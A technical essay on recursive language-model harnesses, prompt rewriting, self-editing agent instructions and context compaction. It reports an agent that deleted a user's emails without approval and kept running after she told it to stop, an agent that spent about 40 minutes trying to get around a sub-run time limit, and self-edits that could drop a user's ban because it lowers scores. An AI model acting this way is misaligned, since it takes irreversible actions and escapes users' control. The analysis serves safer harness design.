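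DeepSeek's drop from 85.0 to 70.0 on S-NIAH is a difference of three tasks out of 20. The OOLONG inputs were also at most 65,536 tokens long. I would put more weight on the run times and on Kimi K2's 27-point loss on OOLONG at depth one. That loss suggests that a model that already reads a text well can do worse when a harness makes it read through sub-calls.

Depth one is still a common choice. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), from November, runs its RLM at that depth.

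### Dividing the problem

An RLM also has to find a good way to split the work. Zhang and colleagues tested this on LongCoT-mini, whose problems have many steps that depend on each other. GPT-5.2 alone solved 38.7% of the problems, and an RLM built on it solved 50.6%.

The average combines large gains and large losses. In chess the rate rose from 36.6% to 93.0%, and in logic from 53.6% to 86.7%. But in mathematics it fell from 26.0% to 5.6%, and in computer science from 40.4% to 11.0%. When Zhang and colleagues added hints about how to break up the problems, mathematics recovered to 32.0%, computer science to 46.0%, and the overall rate rose to 65.6%. They don't give a score for GPT-5.2 alone with the same hints, so some of that improvement may not come from recursion. Still, the RLM had the same model and tools in both conditions, and its mathematics score was nearly six times higher with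 the hints.

The system prompt has a similar effect. On OOLONG, GPT-5 chose better first steps and scored higher when its prompt included an example of an RLM run, even one from an unrelated task.

### Newer models and stronger rivals

GPT-5 is old, and the coding agents that compete with RLMs have since improved. In September 2026, *LongHarness Bench* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues) compared several harnesses on four new tasks whose inputs are mostly 100,000 tokens or slightly longer. The table gives average accuracy and cost per problem for three of the setups, including mini-swe-agent, a small coding agent that works on files through a shell.

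| Model | Model alone | RLM | mini-swe-agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.0% ($0.82) | 53.5% ($4.30) | 68.0% ($0.82) |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5% ($0.95) | 27.0% ($5.48) | 42.5% ($3.00) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10.0% ($0.16) | 10.5% ($0.71) | 25.0% ($0.55) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.0% ($0.34) | 7.5% ($5.66) | 33.0% ($5.32) |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.0% ($0.64) | 0.5% ($6.65) | 0.5% ($4.03) |

The RLM never beat mini-swe-agent on average, and it always cost more. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the comparison, the RLM did worse than the model without a harness.

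In one task, which resembles the earlier example of contradictory witness statements, the model has to find the 15 of 700 memos that conflict with facts stated elsewhere. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the RLM sent pieces of the text to sub-calls and reached 92% at $7.23 per problem. In mini-swe-agent, the same model collected the facts into a table, wrote a script to check them against each other, and reached 100% at $0.58. Once the facts are in a table, ordinary code can compare them without half a million sub-calls.

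In another task, the model is given 200 programs and has to find the pairs that produce the same outputs. The RLM used its sub-calls to work out each program's purpose and sort the programs into groups. But Pham and colleagues had filled each group with near-copies that behave slightly differently, so the RLM had used much of its effort before it got to the hard part, which was telling them apart. It scored 2% at a cost of $7.86, while GPT-5.6 Sol alone scored 44% for $0.78.

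These inputs are short by RLM standards, so the benchmark doesn't test prompts too long for any context window, where RLMs have the clearest advantage. A limit of three million tokens per problem may also have cut off some expensive runs. On 50 OOLONG problems, the RLM raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 64% to 78%, much like the earlier gains with GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder. But mini-swe-agent scored 86% on the same problems at about a seventeenth of the RLM's cost.

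Coding agents have also caught up with the RLM on OOLONG-Pairs, where it used to have its best result. Prime Intellect tested Prime Agent, its RLM-based harness, in August 2026. With Claude Opus 5, Prime Agent scored 0.929 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Claude Code scored 0.922. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Prime Agent scored 0.911 and Codex scored 0.895. The gap was large only with GLM-5.2, an open model, which scored 0.874 in Prime Agent and 0.556 in Pi's harness.

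Other designs keep the recursion but give each sub-call more resources. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer and Paul, June 2026) describes a parent agent that writes a script to start complete agents, each with its own files, tools and planning. It reports a score of 81.36% with GPT-5 on 199 OOLONG problems of up to four million tokens, compared with 71.75% for Codex using the same model.

RLMs have also failed on tasks that don't need them. *DAR* (2026), a June paper on applying written rules, tested an RLM that used the same model for the root and the sub-calls. GPT-5.1's accuracy on a set of airline problems was 0.863 with an ordinary prompt and 0.125 as an RLM. Accuracy fell from 0.692 to 0.114 on problems with a numerical answer, but only from 0.700 to 0.683 on yes-or-no problems. A conventional agent harness scored 0.889 on the airline problems, so access to tools did not cause the drop.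 One possible cause is that rules refer to each other, so a sub-call that reads one rule may miss an exception in another.

### Training a model to be the root

Much of this waste could be because the models had never been trained to run as RLMs. Zhang and colleagues tried to fix that for Qwen3-8B, a small open model that struggled as an RLM. They reasoned that a sub-call is mostly an ordinary request, which the model can already handle, so they only had to teach it the root model's role.

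The training data came from 2,250 runs in which Qwen3-Coder, a much larger model than the one being trained, worked as an RLM on a separate benchmark. Removing runs that scored zero or ended after one turn left 1,072. Each turn of the root model became a training example, with the history up to that point as the input and the root model's next output as the target. Training took very little computing time, 48 hours on H100 chips.

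The trained model, RLM-Qwen3-8B, beat the untrained Qwen3-8B in the same harness by a median of 28% across the four main tasks. It also ran more than three times faster because it made fewer mistakes.

A second experiment used reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The problems came from MRCRv2, which hides several similar passages in a long text and asks the model to reproduce a particular one. Training Qwen3-4B as an RLM on texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens with two such passages improved its scores on texts of 512,000 to a million tokens with eight. This makes sense if the model is learning to write a program, because the code to loop over 20 slices is almost the same as the code to loop over 300.

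### Training with call and return tokens

Yang and colleagues also trained models on their simpler design of calls, returns and a stack of contexts, using special tokens to mark where each call and return begins and ends. The *S* in their theorem is the length of the longest single context, which they call local space. Global space is the total length of all contexts on the stack. Only the longest context has to fit in the model's window.

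The training data comes from replaying a correct solution and cutting it into steps. At each step, the model gets only the context at the top of the stack and learns to write the text up to the next call or return.

In one experiment, a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters worked on satisfiability puzzles, where the task is to decide whether any combination of true and false values can meet a list of conditions. The model picked a value for one variable, called itself on the smaller puzzle that remained, and tried the opposite value if that failed. It had trained only on easy and medium puzzles. It got 98% of easy puzzles right, 95% of medium ones and 64% of hard ones, where guessing gives 50%. Qwen3-235B, a far larger model, got 51.4% on the hard puzzles, but it had no special training for the task, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of recursion.

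The other experiment is a fairer test. Yang and colleagues trained three copies of a tiny model on the same solutions to Go positions on a 4×4 board. One copy used calls and returns, one wrote an ordinary chain of thought, and one kept a single context but could erase and summarize old reasoning. On positions that needed longer searches than any in training, the recursive model reproduced the full search 38.5% of the time, compared with 5.6% for the summarizing model and 1.0% for the chain-of-thought model.

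They also prove that a recursive model with a fixed depth limit can solve no more than a model that keeps one context and summarizes well. The exponential advantage requires depth that grows with the problem. The proof doesn't apply directly to an RLM, because it counts everything that a call stores, and an RLM's REPL holds the entire prompt outside any context.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, a follow-up from September 2026, examines why hiding the other contexts helps. It trains small models to evaluate expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), keeping only the last digit at each step. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, which becomes 6, and adding 1 gives 7. Both models learn from the same calculations, but the chain-of-thought model sees the entire calculation so far, while the recursive model sees only its current subproblem.

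Both models ended up nearly perfect on new expressions of the same kind as in training, though the recursive model needed fewer examples. Training covered calculations of up to 595 tokens. On calculations 1.5 to 2 times as long, the recursive model got 99.6% right and the chain-of-thought model 14.2%. Beyond five times the training length, the recursive model got 76.4% right and the chain-of-thought model 9.7%, which is about the score expected from guessing randomly among ten digits.

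The paper attributes this to shortcuts that the chain-of-thought model learns. For example, if a value from an inner step often happens to equal the final answer in the training data, a model that can see that value may learn to copy it, which works until the calculations change. Let *x* be the full text and Π(*x*) the part that belongs to the current subproblem. A recursive model can only learn rules of the form *g*(Π(*x*)), so its answer can't change when only the surrounding text does. A chain-of-thought model can learn any rule *f*(*x*). The paper proves that if it learns a rule that fits the training data and is simpler than every *g* that also fits, that rule must fail on at least one subproblem from the training data when the subproblem appears alone.

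These experiments gave the models correct decompositions to learn from. An RLM working on a new problem has to come up with its own, and the LongCoT-mini results suggest that a lot goes wrong at this step.

### Recursion in working agents

In August 2026, Prime Intellect reported that Prime Agent, an RLM-based agent, scored 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5, compared with an official result of 30% without Prime Agent. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules by playing. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the score measures how few actions a player needs as well as whether it finishes.

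It is hard to say how much recursion contributed. The 30% is a published figure, not a matched run, because Prime Intellect's own runs with Claude Code and Codex scored below the published results. Prime Intellect acknowledges that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. Other harnesses have done as well or better with the same model. NVIDIA reported 100% in 2026 with its AVO system, and Strands Agents reported 99.95% with what it calls a minimal harness. A good harness clearly matters a great deal in these games, but it may not need to be recursive.

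Agents that are free to recurse deeply don't always do so. In a seven-day run of the factory-building game Factorio, Claude Sonnet 5 started 633 sub-agents through Prime Agent, in 149 waves with at most seven running at once. The sub-agents could also start sub-agents, but the work stayed one level deep. In another of Prime Intellect's tests, where agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, the choice of harness made little difference to the final records. Prime Intellect thinks current models leave many of the harness's features unused because they were never trained with them.

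Headlong's agent Audel mostly stopped using recursion because a 30-second limit kept ending its sub-runs. Audel spent about 40 minutes trying to get around the limit, then started few new sub-runs, so the number of results merged into its trajectory fell from 32 a day to one. These counts measure how often Audel used recursion, not whether it helped, and Laude still judges most changes to the agent by impression. Laude hopes to persuade Audel to try recursion again. Keeping Audel thinking in the background costs $1 to $2 an hour, whether or not it starts sub-runs.

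## Rewriting the request: what the model may change and what gets lost

An ordinary chatbot's model receives a request in the person's own words. In an RLM, most of the work happens in sub-calls, and the root model's code determines what each one receives. Some agents can also edit the instructions that apply to all their later work. So "the model rewrites its prompt" can mean anything from selecting a harmless excerpt to permanently changing how the agent behaves.

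Suppose a person types, "Summarize these 300 emails. Do not reply to any until I approve." The first sentence sets a task, and the second restricts what the agent may do. A model can do five things to this request.

1. **Read part of it.** The root model prints the first 500 characters. The stored prompt stays the same, and the root model can print the rest at any time.
2. **Transform a copy.** Code splits the text into a list of emails and saves the list under a new name. The original is still there under the old name, so the root model can go back to it.
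3. **Overwrite the stored prompt.** Code saves a shortened text under the old name. The session no longer contains the original, so only the harness or the person can restore it, from a copy of their own.
4. **Write a new prompt for a sub-call.** The root model still has the original, but the sub-call gets only the new text and usually has no way to look up the old one.
5. **Edit standing instructions.** These are the system prompts, skills (stored procedures) and memory that the harness supplies to later calls. The old wording survives only if the harness saves earlier versions, and then anyone with access to those versions can restore it.

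The model can easily overwrite the prompt by accident, because Zhang and colleagues' algorithm keeps it in the same session state as every other variable and doesn't protect it. A line such as `context = context[:10000]` would delete most of the emails, and later code would treat what remained as the whole prompt. A harness receives the original text at the start, so it could prevent this by resetting the variable after every turn.

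### Losing the second sentence

The root model starts a run with only a short prefix of the prompt in its context. The example's two sentences total 64 characters, so almost any prefix would include both if they came first. But people often add things at the end. If someone types the first sentence, pastes in the emails and then adds the second, that second sentence starts about 450,000 characters into the prompt (at 1,500 characters per email). The prefix then contains only "Summarize these 300 emails" and the start of the first email, which looks like a complete request.

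The code might then split the text wherever a new email begins. The last piece would contain email 300 followed by the person's second sentence. A sub-call that summarizes this piece could easily report that the sender of email 300 doesn't want replies yet. The output would still include the restriction, but as a fact about email 300 rather than an instruction from the person.

The obvious fix is to keep the request separate from the long text, and implementations differ in how they do this. In the official RLM library, the prompt becomes the `context` variable, according to the *REPL Environments* part of its documentation. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the system prompt refers to a "query" with associated context and instructs the root model to look through all the context before answering. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* shows separate arguments for the text (`context`)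 and the task (`task_prompt`).

DSPy's *RLM* describes a similar split in DSPy, a Python framework for programs that call language models. The developer's task instructions go into the root model's prompt, while the inputs become variables. The root model sees each variable's name, type, length and a short preview. A ban on replies would therefore reach the root model if it were in the task instructions, but it could fall outside the preview if the developer passed the person's whole message as an input.

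Passing the request and the material as separate arguments helps only if someone has already separated them. When an agent fetches the emails itself, they are already separate, because the person's message contains only the request. If the person pastes everything into one chat message, a program or a model has to work out where the request ends.

Even a root model that has read both sentences may pass on only one:

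```
for email in emails:
    notes.append(llm_query("Summarize this email in one sentence:\n" + email))
```

This is a sensible prompt for the job, and it leaves out the ban on replies. (In DSPy the loop would fail after 50 emails, because 50 sub-calls per run is the default limit. The root model would have to write another prompt that covers at least six emails at a time.)

### When the omission matters

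Leaving out the ban does no harm here because a plain sub-call has no REPL and can only return text. If a sub-call wrote a reply to an email, the reply would only be stored in a Python list. Repeating the ban in all 300 prompts would add tokens without making anything safer.

It's different if the sub-call can act. In Prime Intellect's Prime Agent, sub-agents can run code and communicate in the same ways as the root agent. Their access to files, the network and login credentials depends on the environment they run in. Suppose a sub-agent has access to a mail account and the root agent tells it to "deal with the emails from suppliers". The sub-agent could reasonably reply to the suppliers. It could message the root agent to ask first, but nothing in its instructions suggests that it needs to.

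Whether the model's code can send an email depends more on its permissions than on recursion depth. By default, DSPy runs the code in a sandbox with no access to files or the network, so the code can send an email only through a tool that the developer has added. In the official library's `local` environment, the code runs on the user's machine with the same privileges as the program that started it, so the root model could write code that sends an email without making any sub-calls.

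The root model needs to see the ban even when its sub-calls have no tools. A sub-call's summary might include "urgent, needs an answer by noon", and a root model that can send email but never saw the ban might answer. Once the root model has seen the ban, its code can store the exact sentence in a variable and include it in the prompt of every sub-agent that has tools, which adds about ten tokens to each prompt.

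### An inbox in February 2026

Nearly the same thing happened to Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, an AI agent running on a Mac mini. In a post that Willison (2026) quotes, Yue says she told the agent to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails without her approval.

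A screenshot Yue posted shows her using her phone to try to stop the agent. At 6:00 PM she asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, then to stop again in capital letters. The agent kept running commands, including one with a comment about looping "until we clear everything old", so Yue ran to the Mac mini to stop it.

Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman (2026), reporting for *Fortune*, writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), in a summary labeled as AI-generated, puts the number at hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete emails. The commands in the screenshot and Yue's description strongly suggest that the agent deleted some emails, but they don't establish how many.

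Yue blamed compaction. The workflow had run well on a small test inbox for weeks, but her real inbox was so large that the harness had to compact the history, and her instruction was lost. This is plausible because she had given the instruction near the start of the task, and compaction replaces older text. A summary of work in progress also tends to record what the agent has done and found, and obeying a ban produces no event to record. The small inbox couldn't have revealed the problem if it never triggered compaction.

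Compaction doesn't explain why the agent kept going after Yue told it to stop, though. Those messages were new, so an earlier compaction can't have removed them. Either they didn't reach the model while it was working, or they did and it carried on, but the screenshot doesn't show which.

Standing instructions may also have contributed. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, another user suggested that the agent had instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all those she could find in its files, but might have missed something. If she had, compaction could have removed her instruction to wait while the instruction to be proactive remained, because a harness can reload a standing instruction from its file for every call, while an instruction typed into the chat may appear only once.

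Keeping the full record on disk only partly helps. Prime Agent saves the original events when it compacts, and the model can retrieve them from the REPL, but it needs some sign that the summary left something out. It would be safer for the harness to copy the person's messages word for word into each new context, however many tiers of summary it uses for the rest. Those messages are usually short compared with the tool outputs that fill the window.

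### Continual Harness

Some agents edit their standing instructions on purpose. In *Continual Harness*, Karten describes an agent whose harness has four editable parts: the system prompt, sub-agents, skills and memory. The agent can create, read, update and delete skills, memories and sub-agents while it works. A separate model call, the Refiner, rereads the raw trajectory at regular intervals and rewrites all four parts without restarting the task.

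In Karten's notation, the state of the harness at step *t* is *z*ₜ = (*p*ₜ, *G*ₜ, *K*ₜ, *M*ₜ), and the model chooses its action *a*ₜ from the current observation *o*ₜ and that state:

*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *o*ₜ, *z*ₜ)

The model π has fixed weights, so whatever the agent learns has to be stored in *z*ₜ. One edit to *z*ₜ can therefore change every later action, which makes the method powerful but also means that a bad edit can harm all of those actions.

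Karten tested Continual Harness with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. It scored 20.54% and cost $774 in total. Hermes, another agent that can save skills, scored 8.25% with the same model and cost $5,674. About 62% of Continual Harness's game actions came from saved skills, which let it reuse routines on later levels without working them out again. Hermes mostly wrote new code each time and used only 0.07% of its tool calls to save skills or memories.

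Some of the cost gap comes from different stopping rules. Continual Harness had to stop a game once it had used more than five times the human baseline of actions on a level, or 5,000 actions or $100 in total. Hermes could go on for 10,000 actions. These rules also exaggerate the efficiency gap on completed levels, where Continual Harness used 1.48 times as many actions as humans and Hermes used 15.30 times as many. The difference in scores is more convincing, because the extra actions gave Hermes more chances to finish levels, and it finished 70 to Continual Harness's 64. But the test compares two whole harnesses, so it doesn't show how much the self-editing contributed.

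Karten acknowledges that misleading evidence can corrupt what the agent stores. For ARC-AGI-3, each memory has a confidence rating from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (a rule confirmed repeatedly). This should make an early guess less likely to be mistaken for an established rule, as long as the model rates its guesses accurately.

Prime Agent includes a more cautious version of Continual Harness. The agent can't change its base prompt, but can add notes on behavior, remembered facts, skills and descriptions of sub-agents to it. The harness applies each edit between turns, records what led to it and what it was meant to achieve, and keeps earlier versions so edits can be undone. Some entries apply only to the current session, while global ones carry over to later sessions.

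In the email example, the agent might save "the user wants approval before replies" as a note and later delete it as outdated. Prime Agent would still have the old version, but someone would have to notice that the note was gone. *AgentStream* (2026), a study of agents that learn over a stream of tasks, describes a harness in which a model reviews each finished session and can call `edit_prompt`, which replaces the entire system prompt. The model has instructions to read the current version first, but a rule in the old prompt survives only if the model copies it into the new one.

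### Better scores, worse instructions

An agent that edits its own instructions needs a way to tell good edits from bad ones, usually a score on a fixed set of tasks. *RRSI* (Xia, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied how selecting edits by this score affects performance outside that set. In each round of the basic method, the agent attempts the tasks, a model reads the results and proposes changes to the harness, and the next round starts from the version with the best score.

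The main comparison used Claude Opus 4.8 on Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work. The harness was edited using 120 Harvey LAB tasks, then tested on 40 others and on three benchmarks of office work.

| Harness | Tasks used for editing | New Harvey LAB tasks | Three other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited | 89.4 | 86.9 | 39.7 | 1.56 million |
| Unrestricted self-editing | 92.8 | 88.9 | 40.3 | 3.80 million |
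| RRSI | 90.5 | 89.2 | 43.6 | 2.42 million |

Unrestricted self-editing raised scores by 3.4 points on the practice tasks but by only 0.6 on the other benchmarks, and it used more than twice as many tokens. Scores also rose by 2 points on new Harvey LAB tasks, so the edits did more than store answers. They seem to be tailored to the kind of work in that benchmark. A developer who tested only on new tasks of the same kind would have concluded that the edits worked well.

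RRSI, short for Regularized Recursive Self-Improvement, lets the agent edit any part of the harness but restricts how it does so. One restriction is a limit on the number of separate edits in a proposal. In round *t* of *T*, up to rounding, the limit is

*b*ₜ = *b*_min + (*b*_max − *b*_min) × ½(1 + cos(π*t*/*T*))

If the limit on edits per proposal starts at five and ends at one, for example, it is three at the halfway point. With fewer edits, it is easier to tell which one changed the score. The proposing model also sees a record of earlier attempts, including failed ones.

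Before a proposal is tested, another model call rejects edits that mention particular tasks, names or answers. Xia and colleagues ran the unedited harness several times to measure how much its score varies by chance. A new version's score may not fall below the best so far by more than that amount. If a version uses more tokens, its score has to rise enough to justify them. The method also marks parts of the harness as candidates for deletion if they haven't produced a gain for some time.

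The result was a smaller gain on the practice tasks and a larger one elsewhere. Removing the rules for accepting edits lowered the average on the other benchmarks from 43.6 to 41.0, and removing the limits on proposals lowered it to 41.9. In engineering design, where answers are scored by simulations rather than a model, RRSI gained 4.3 points on a benchmark not used for practice. This makes it less likely that the edits only taught the agent to write answers that a judging model scores highly.

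A smaller experiment shows how much practice scores can mislead. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) deliberately used the same 20 questions to propose and to check edits to an agent's memory and its choice of evidence. After ten rounds, the agent's score on those questions had risen by 24.44 points. On 100 separate test questions, the gain peaked at 5.06 points after the first round, and by round ten the agent scored 2.15 points below its starting score.

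Edits can also damage what worked before. *GUARD* (2026) tested self-editing agents on changing streams of tasks and found that new edits overwrote earlier skills, sometimes so much that the agents did worse than the same model with no edits. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) describes a related problem, in which an agent stores an overly general lesson from one task and then applies it where it doesn't fit.

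None of these scores would necessarily detect the loss of a ban on replies. If a benchmark counts how many emails an agent has dealt with, waiting for approval lowers the score, so an edit that removes the wait would look like an improvement. Even RRSI's pruning could remove such a rule, because a ban that the agent obeys may never raise a score and so may look unnecessary. To prevent this, the practice tasks would have to include cases where breaking the rule lowers the score, or the rule would have to be stored somewhere the agent can't edit, like Prime Agent's base prompt.

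### Whose words are these?

Many of these operations put the model's words where a person's words would normally go. A sub-call receives the root model's text as its request. After compaction, a model's summary of what the person wanted can replace what the person wrote. Konwinski's Fibonacci loop was an extreme case because the model's wrong number reached the next call in the same place as the original instructions, with nothing to mark it as the model's mistake.

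The model's words can also gain priority when they enter the system prompt, since harnesses such as Codex give system messages the highest priority. In Continual Harness the system prompt contains the agent's current hypotheses and plans, and *AgentStream* inserts the agent's memory into the system prompt. A guess the model made on Monday can therefore take priority over anything the person types on Tuesday.

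In the email example, suppose the agent summarizes its progress as "Drafted replies to 12 urgent emails. Next step: send them." The person never approved the replies. But if this summary replaces the conversation, the next call receives a plan with no record of who made it, and sending the emails looks like finishing the task.

Yue's case may have involved something similar. One of the agent's commands was meant to trash everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its "keep list". The instruction Yue quoted contains neither a date nor a keep list, but it asked for suggestions about what to delete. The agent may have suggested the date and, after compaction, treated its suggestion as the plan. The date could also have come from an earlier message of Yue's.

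A harness can reduce this confusion by recording who wrote each piece of text and showing this to the model. Karten's confidence rating similarly records certainty, but a rule can be certain without having come from the user. The label "Approved by the user" should link to the message containing the approval, so that a program can check that the message exists.

### When a rewrite serves the person better

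A harness should sometimes let the root model reword the request for a sub-call. "Summarize these 300 emails" doesn't suit a sub-call that receives only one email. It is also ambiguous, because the person could want 300 short summaries or a single page about all of them. If the root model infers from earlier messages that the person wants to know which emails need a decision, a prompt such as "State in one sentence what decision this email asks for, or write 'none'" will produce a more useful result than the original wording.

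In the festival run, the root model also sent its sub-calls smaller questions instead of the original one. RRSI's gains on unfamiliar benchmarks are evidence that editing standing instructions can also help. DSPy lets developers run an optimizer, a program that tries changes to the instructions and keeps those that score better on a chosen measure.

These cases have a correct answer or a score to check the rewrite against. With an ordinary request, often only the person can tell whether the rewrite is what they meant. The root model can still safely make the first sentence of the email request more specific, because the person can read a poor summary and ask for another. But if it rewrites the second sentence as "avoid unnecessary replies", a sub-agent may send an email that nobody can take back.

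## The persistent thought stream: one record, many views

In most agents, compaction replaces old history with a summary that later model calls use. Headlong, which Laude and MIT released in August 2026, keeps the full history and treats the summary as one view of it. The harness writes the model's thoughts, its actions and everything that arrives from outside into a single continuing record, the thought stream, and builds the input for each model call from that record.

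Suppose Audel, the Headlong agent that Laude's team shares, is investigating a failing test, and Ana asks on Slack when the demo is. Her question goes into the stream after the test output. The next entry might be a thought about the demo, a command that sends Ana a reply, or another thought about the test.

A chat session, by contrast, begins with one person's message and covers that person's conversation. Audel's stream has no such boundaries, since Slack, Telegram and a mobile app all feed into it. Audel can also choose not to reply. When a teammate asked it to pass on a message, Audel declined, and a status line under the teammate's follow-up showed that Audel had read the follow-up and chosen not to answer.

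A plain chat transcript also has no place for a thought that the other person shouldn't read. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Parviz and colleagues, 2026) defines a class of tasks in which an agent has to keep something hidden while giving consistent public answers. In Hangman, the host has to pick a word and stick to it. A chatbot whose only memory is the visible conversation either writes the word where the player can read it or has no fixed word. An agent with a thought stream can keep the word in an earlier thought that the player doesn't see.

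A memory database holds selected facts, such as "Ana prefers short emails". OpenClaw, the agent that Summer Yue connected to her inbox, relies on selection of this kind. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, describe its memory as a set of text files, including a curated long-term memory and daily logs. Just before compaction, OpenClaw prompts the model to save anything important, so these files may lack whatever the model overlooks. The thought stream skips the selection and also keeps the order of events and the reasons for a decision. (Headlong has a separate memory store too, for lessons that the agent has distilled from experience.)

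A debugging log may be just as complete, but the agent would run the same without it. If someone deleted Headlong's trajectory files, Audel's next thought would have nothing to build on. In many coding agents, the full history is closer to a debugging log. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) points out that these agents keep it in storage but send the model only the compacted version.

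### Files that fork and merge

Headlong stores the stream in JSONL files, where each line is one complete entry. The files are append-only, so the software adds new lines without changing the old ones. If Ana asks Audel to forget something, her request becomes a new entry, and the thing she wanted it to forget stays in the file.

Laude describes the whole trajectory as a directed acyclic graph. Each step points back to the step or steps before it, and following the pointers never leads back to where you started. The trajectory forks where two steps follow the same one, and merges where one step follows two. Git, the version control system, uses the same structure.

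Suppose at step 100 Audel starts a sub-run to find the cause of a bug. The sub-run takes 30 steps on its own branch while the main branch continues to step 110. Step 111 merges the sub-run's result into the main branch. Only the result needs to go into Audel's context, and the 30 steps behind it stay on disk in case the result looks wrong.

A sub-run can read the branch it came from, so a sub-agent that never received the ban on replying to emails could still find the person's exact words, but only by looking them up.

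An agent can also use a fork to experiment on itself. It copies Headlong's code, and optionally its own trajectory, then changes something in the copy and runs it. If the change works, the agent merges it back. Otherwise it discards the copy, which leaves the original files unchanged but can't undo an action such as sending an email.

Prime Intellect's Prime Agent has similar session files, also append-only and in JSONL. To start a branch, the software moves a pointer to an earlier entry and continues from there. The command `/tree` recovers the full history. Compaction summaries go into the same file as ordinary entries. But each Prime Agent session has its own history, while everyone who talks to a Headlong agent adds to the same one. Prime Agent also needs a snapshot of its Python session to recover from a crash, because the session file doesn't hold the agent's whole state.

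### The context as a view

Tirmazi and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as a loop that keeps overwriting the agent's state. If *I*ₜ is the state before a call and *e*ₜ is what the call and its commands add, then

*I*ₜ₊₁ = compact(*I*ₜ) + *e*ₜ

Each compaction therefore works on whatever earlier compactions left. Headlong separates the trajectory *T* from the context *C*:

*T*ₜ₊₁ = *T*ₜ + *e*ₜ

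*C*ₜ = view(*T*ₜ)

Laude calls the context a projection of the trajectory. The next context can include something the last one left out, and if Laude writes a better summarizer, Headlong can apply it to thoughts from months ago. A system that discards the originals can't do this. *The Missing Memory Hierarchy* (2026), for example, describes an operation that replaces a range of turns with a model-written summary. The summary records what was decided or built but not the steps that led there, and the system doesn't store the original turns.

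Other Headlong tools produce different views of the same files. A program called `recap` summarizes a trajectory into themes and episodes, and a web dashboard shows people the agent's thoughts as they arrive.

### Tiered compaction, step by step

Early versions of the agent had poor short-term memory, which Laude calls catastrophic for an agent that runs all the time. Headlong now keeps the entire trajectory in the context, with older parts in progressively less detail. The numbers below are illustrative, not Headlong's actual settings.

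Suppose the trajectory has 4,096 steps of 200 tokens each, or 819,200 tokens in total.

1. The harness copies the latest 64 steps word for word, which takes 12,800 tokens.
2. It summarizes the 64 steps before those in 3,200 tokens.
3. It summarizes the 128 steps before those, also in 3,200 tokens.
4. It continues backward, doubling the number of steps each time but not the length of the summary, until it reaches step 1.
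5. It sends the model all six summaries, oldest first, followed by the 64 full steps.

| Steps | Number of steps | Full length in tokens | Tokens in the context | Tokens per step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2,048 | 2,048 | 409,600 | 3,200 | 1.6 |
| 2,049–3,072 | 1,024 | 204,800 | 3,200 | 3.1 |
| 3,073–3,584 | 512 | 102,400 | 3,200 | 6.3 |
| 3,585–3,840 | 256 | 51,200 | 3,200 | 12.5 |
| 3,841–3,968 | 128 | 25,600 | 3,200 | 25 |
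| 3,969–4,032 | 64 | 12,800 | 3,200 | 50 |
| 4,033–4,096 | 64 | 12,800 | 12,800 | 200 |

The context comes to 32,000 tokens, about 4% of the full record. Each doubling of the record adds one summary to the context, so even a million steps would take fewer than 60,000 tokens. But the oldest half of the agent's history always gets 3,200 tokens, which at a million steps is about one token for every 160 steps.

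Rewriting all the summaries for every thought would be far too expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues list Claude Fable 5 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, summarizing the 4,032 older steps once would cost about $9, several times what an hour of Audel's background thinking costs on other models.

A harness therefore has to save its summaries and reuse them. It can cover 128 steps with less computation by combining two existing summaries of 64 steps each. But by the time a step reaches the oldest tier, it has been summarized six times, and later summaries can't restore what earlier ones dropped. Codex warns its users that repeated compaction can make the model less accurate. The harness can avoid this by going back to the raw steps, which takes more computation.

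### What the agent can look up and what it can't notice

Laude says the tiers act as an index. If a summary mentions that Audel fixed the Slack connection with Ana, Audel can search the trajectory for "Slack" and read the original entries. It can also find things that no summary mentions, if it has a term to search for. If Ben asks whether anyone ever mentioned a particular software library, Audel can usually find out with one search for the library's name.

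Tirmazi and colleagues tested a model that had only a summary and no way to search the original. They put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the context of Claude Opus 4.8. They then had Anthropic's compaction service summarize the list, and told it in the prompt that later questions would only be about whether a given address was on the list. Half of the 200 questions were about addresses on the list. Working from the summary, the model got between 50.5% and 55.5% wrong in three runs, which is no better than guessing. With the full list in its context, it got 2% wrong. In one run with a summary, it answered "no" for 97% of the addresses on the list.

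A long list of addresses is especially hard to summarize, and the summaries were short, at around 1,800 characters. But even a much better method, such as a Bloom filter, a data structure designed for this kind of question, would get about a third of the answers wrong at that size.

Tirmazi and colleagues prove that compaction is equivalent to a known problem in communication theory. Alice has the whole history and sends Bob one message of limited length. Bob then receives a question that Alice didn't know about, and has to answer it from her message. Suppose the history is a list of *N* items out of *U* possible ones. To let Bob answer every question about what was on the list correctly, Alice's message needs at least

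*N* log₂(*U*/*N*) bits

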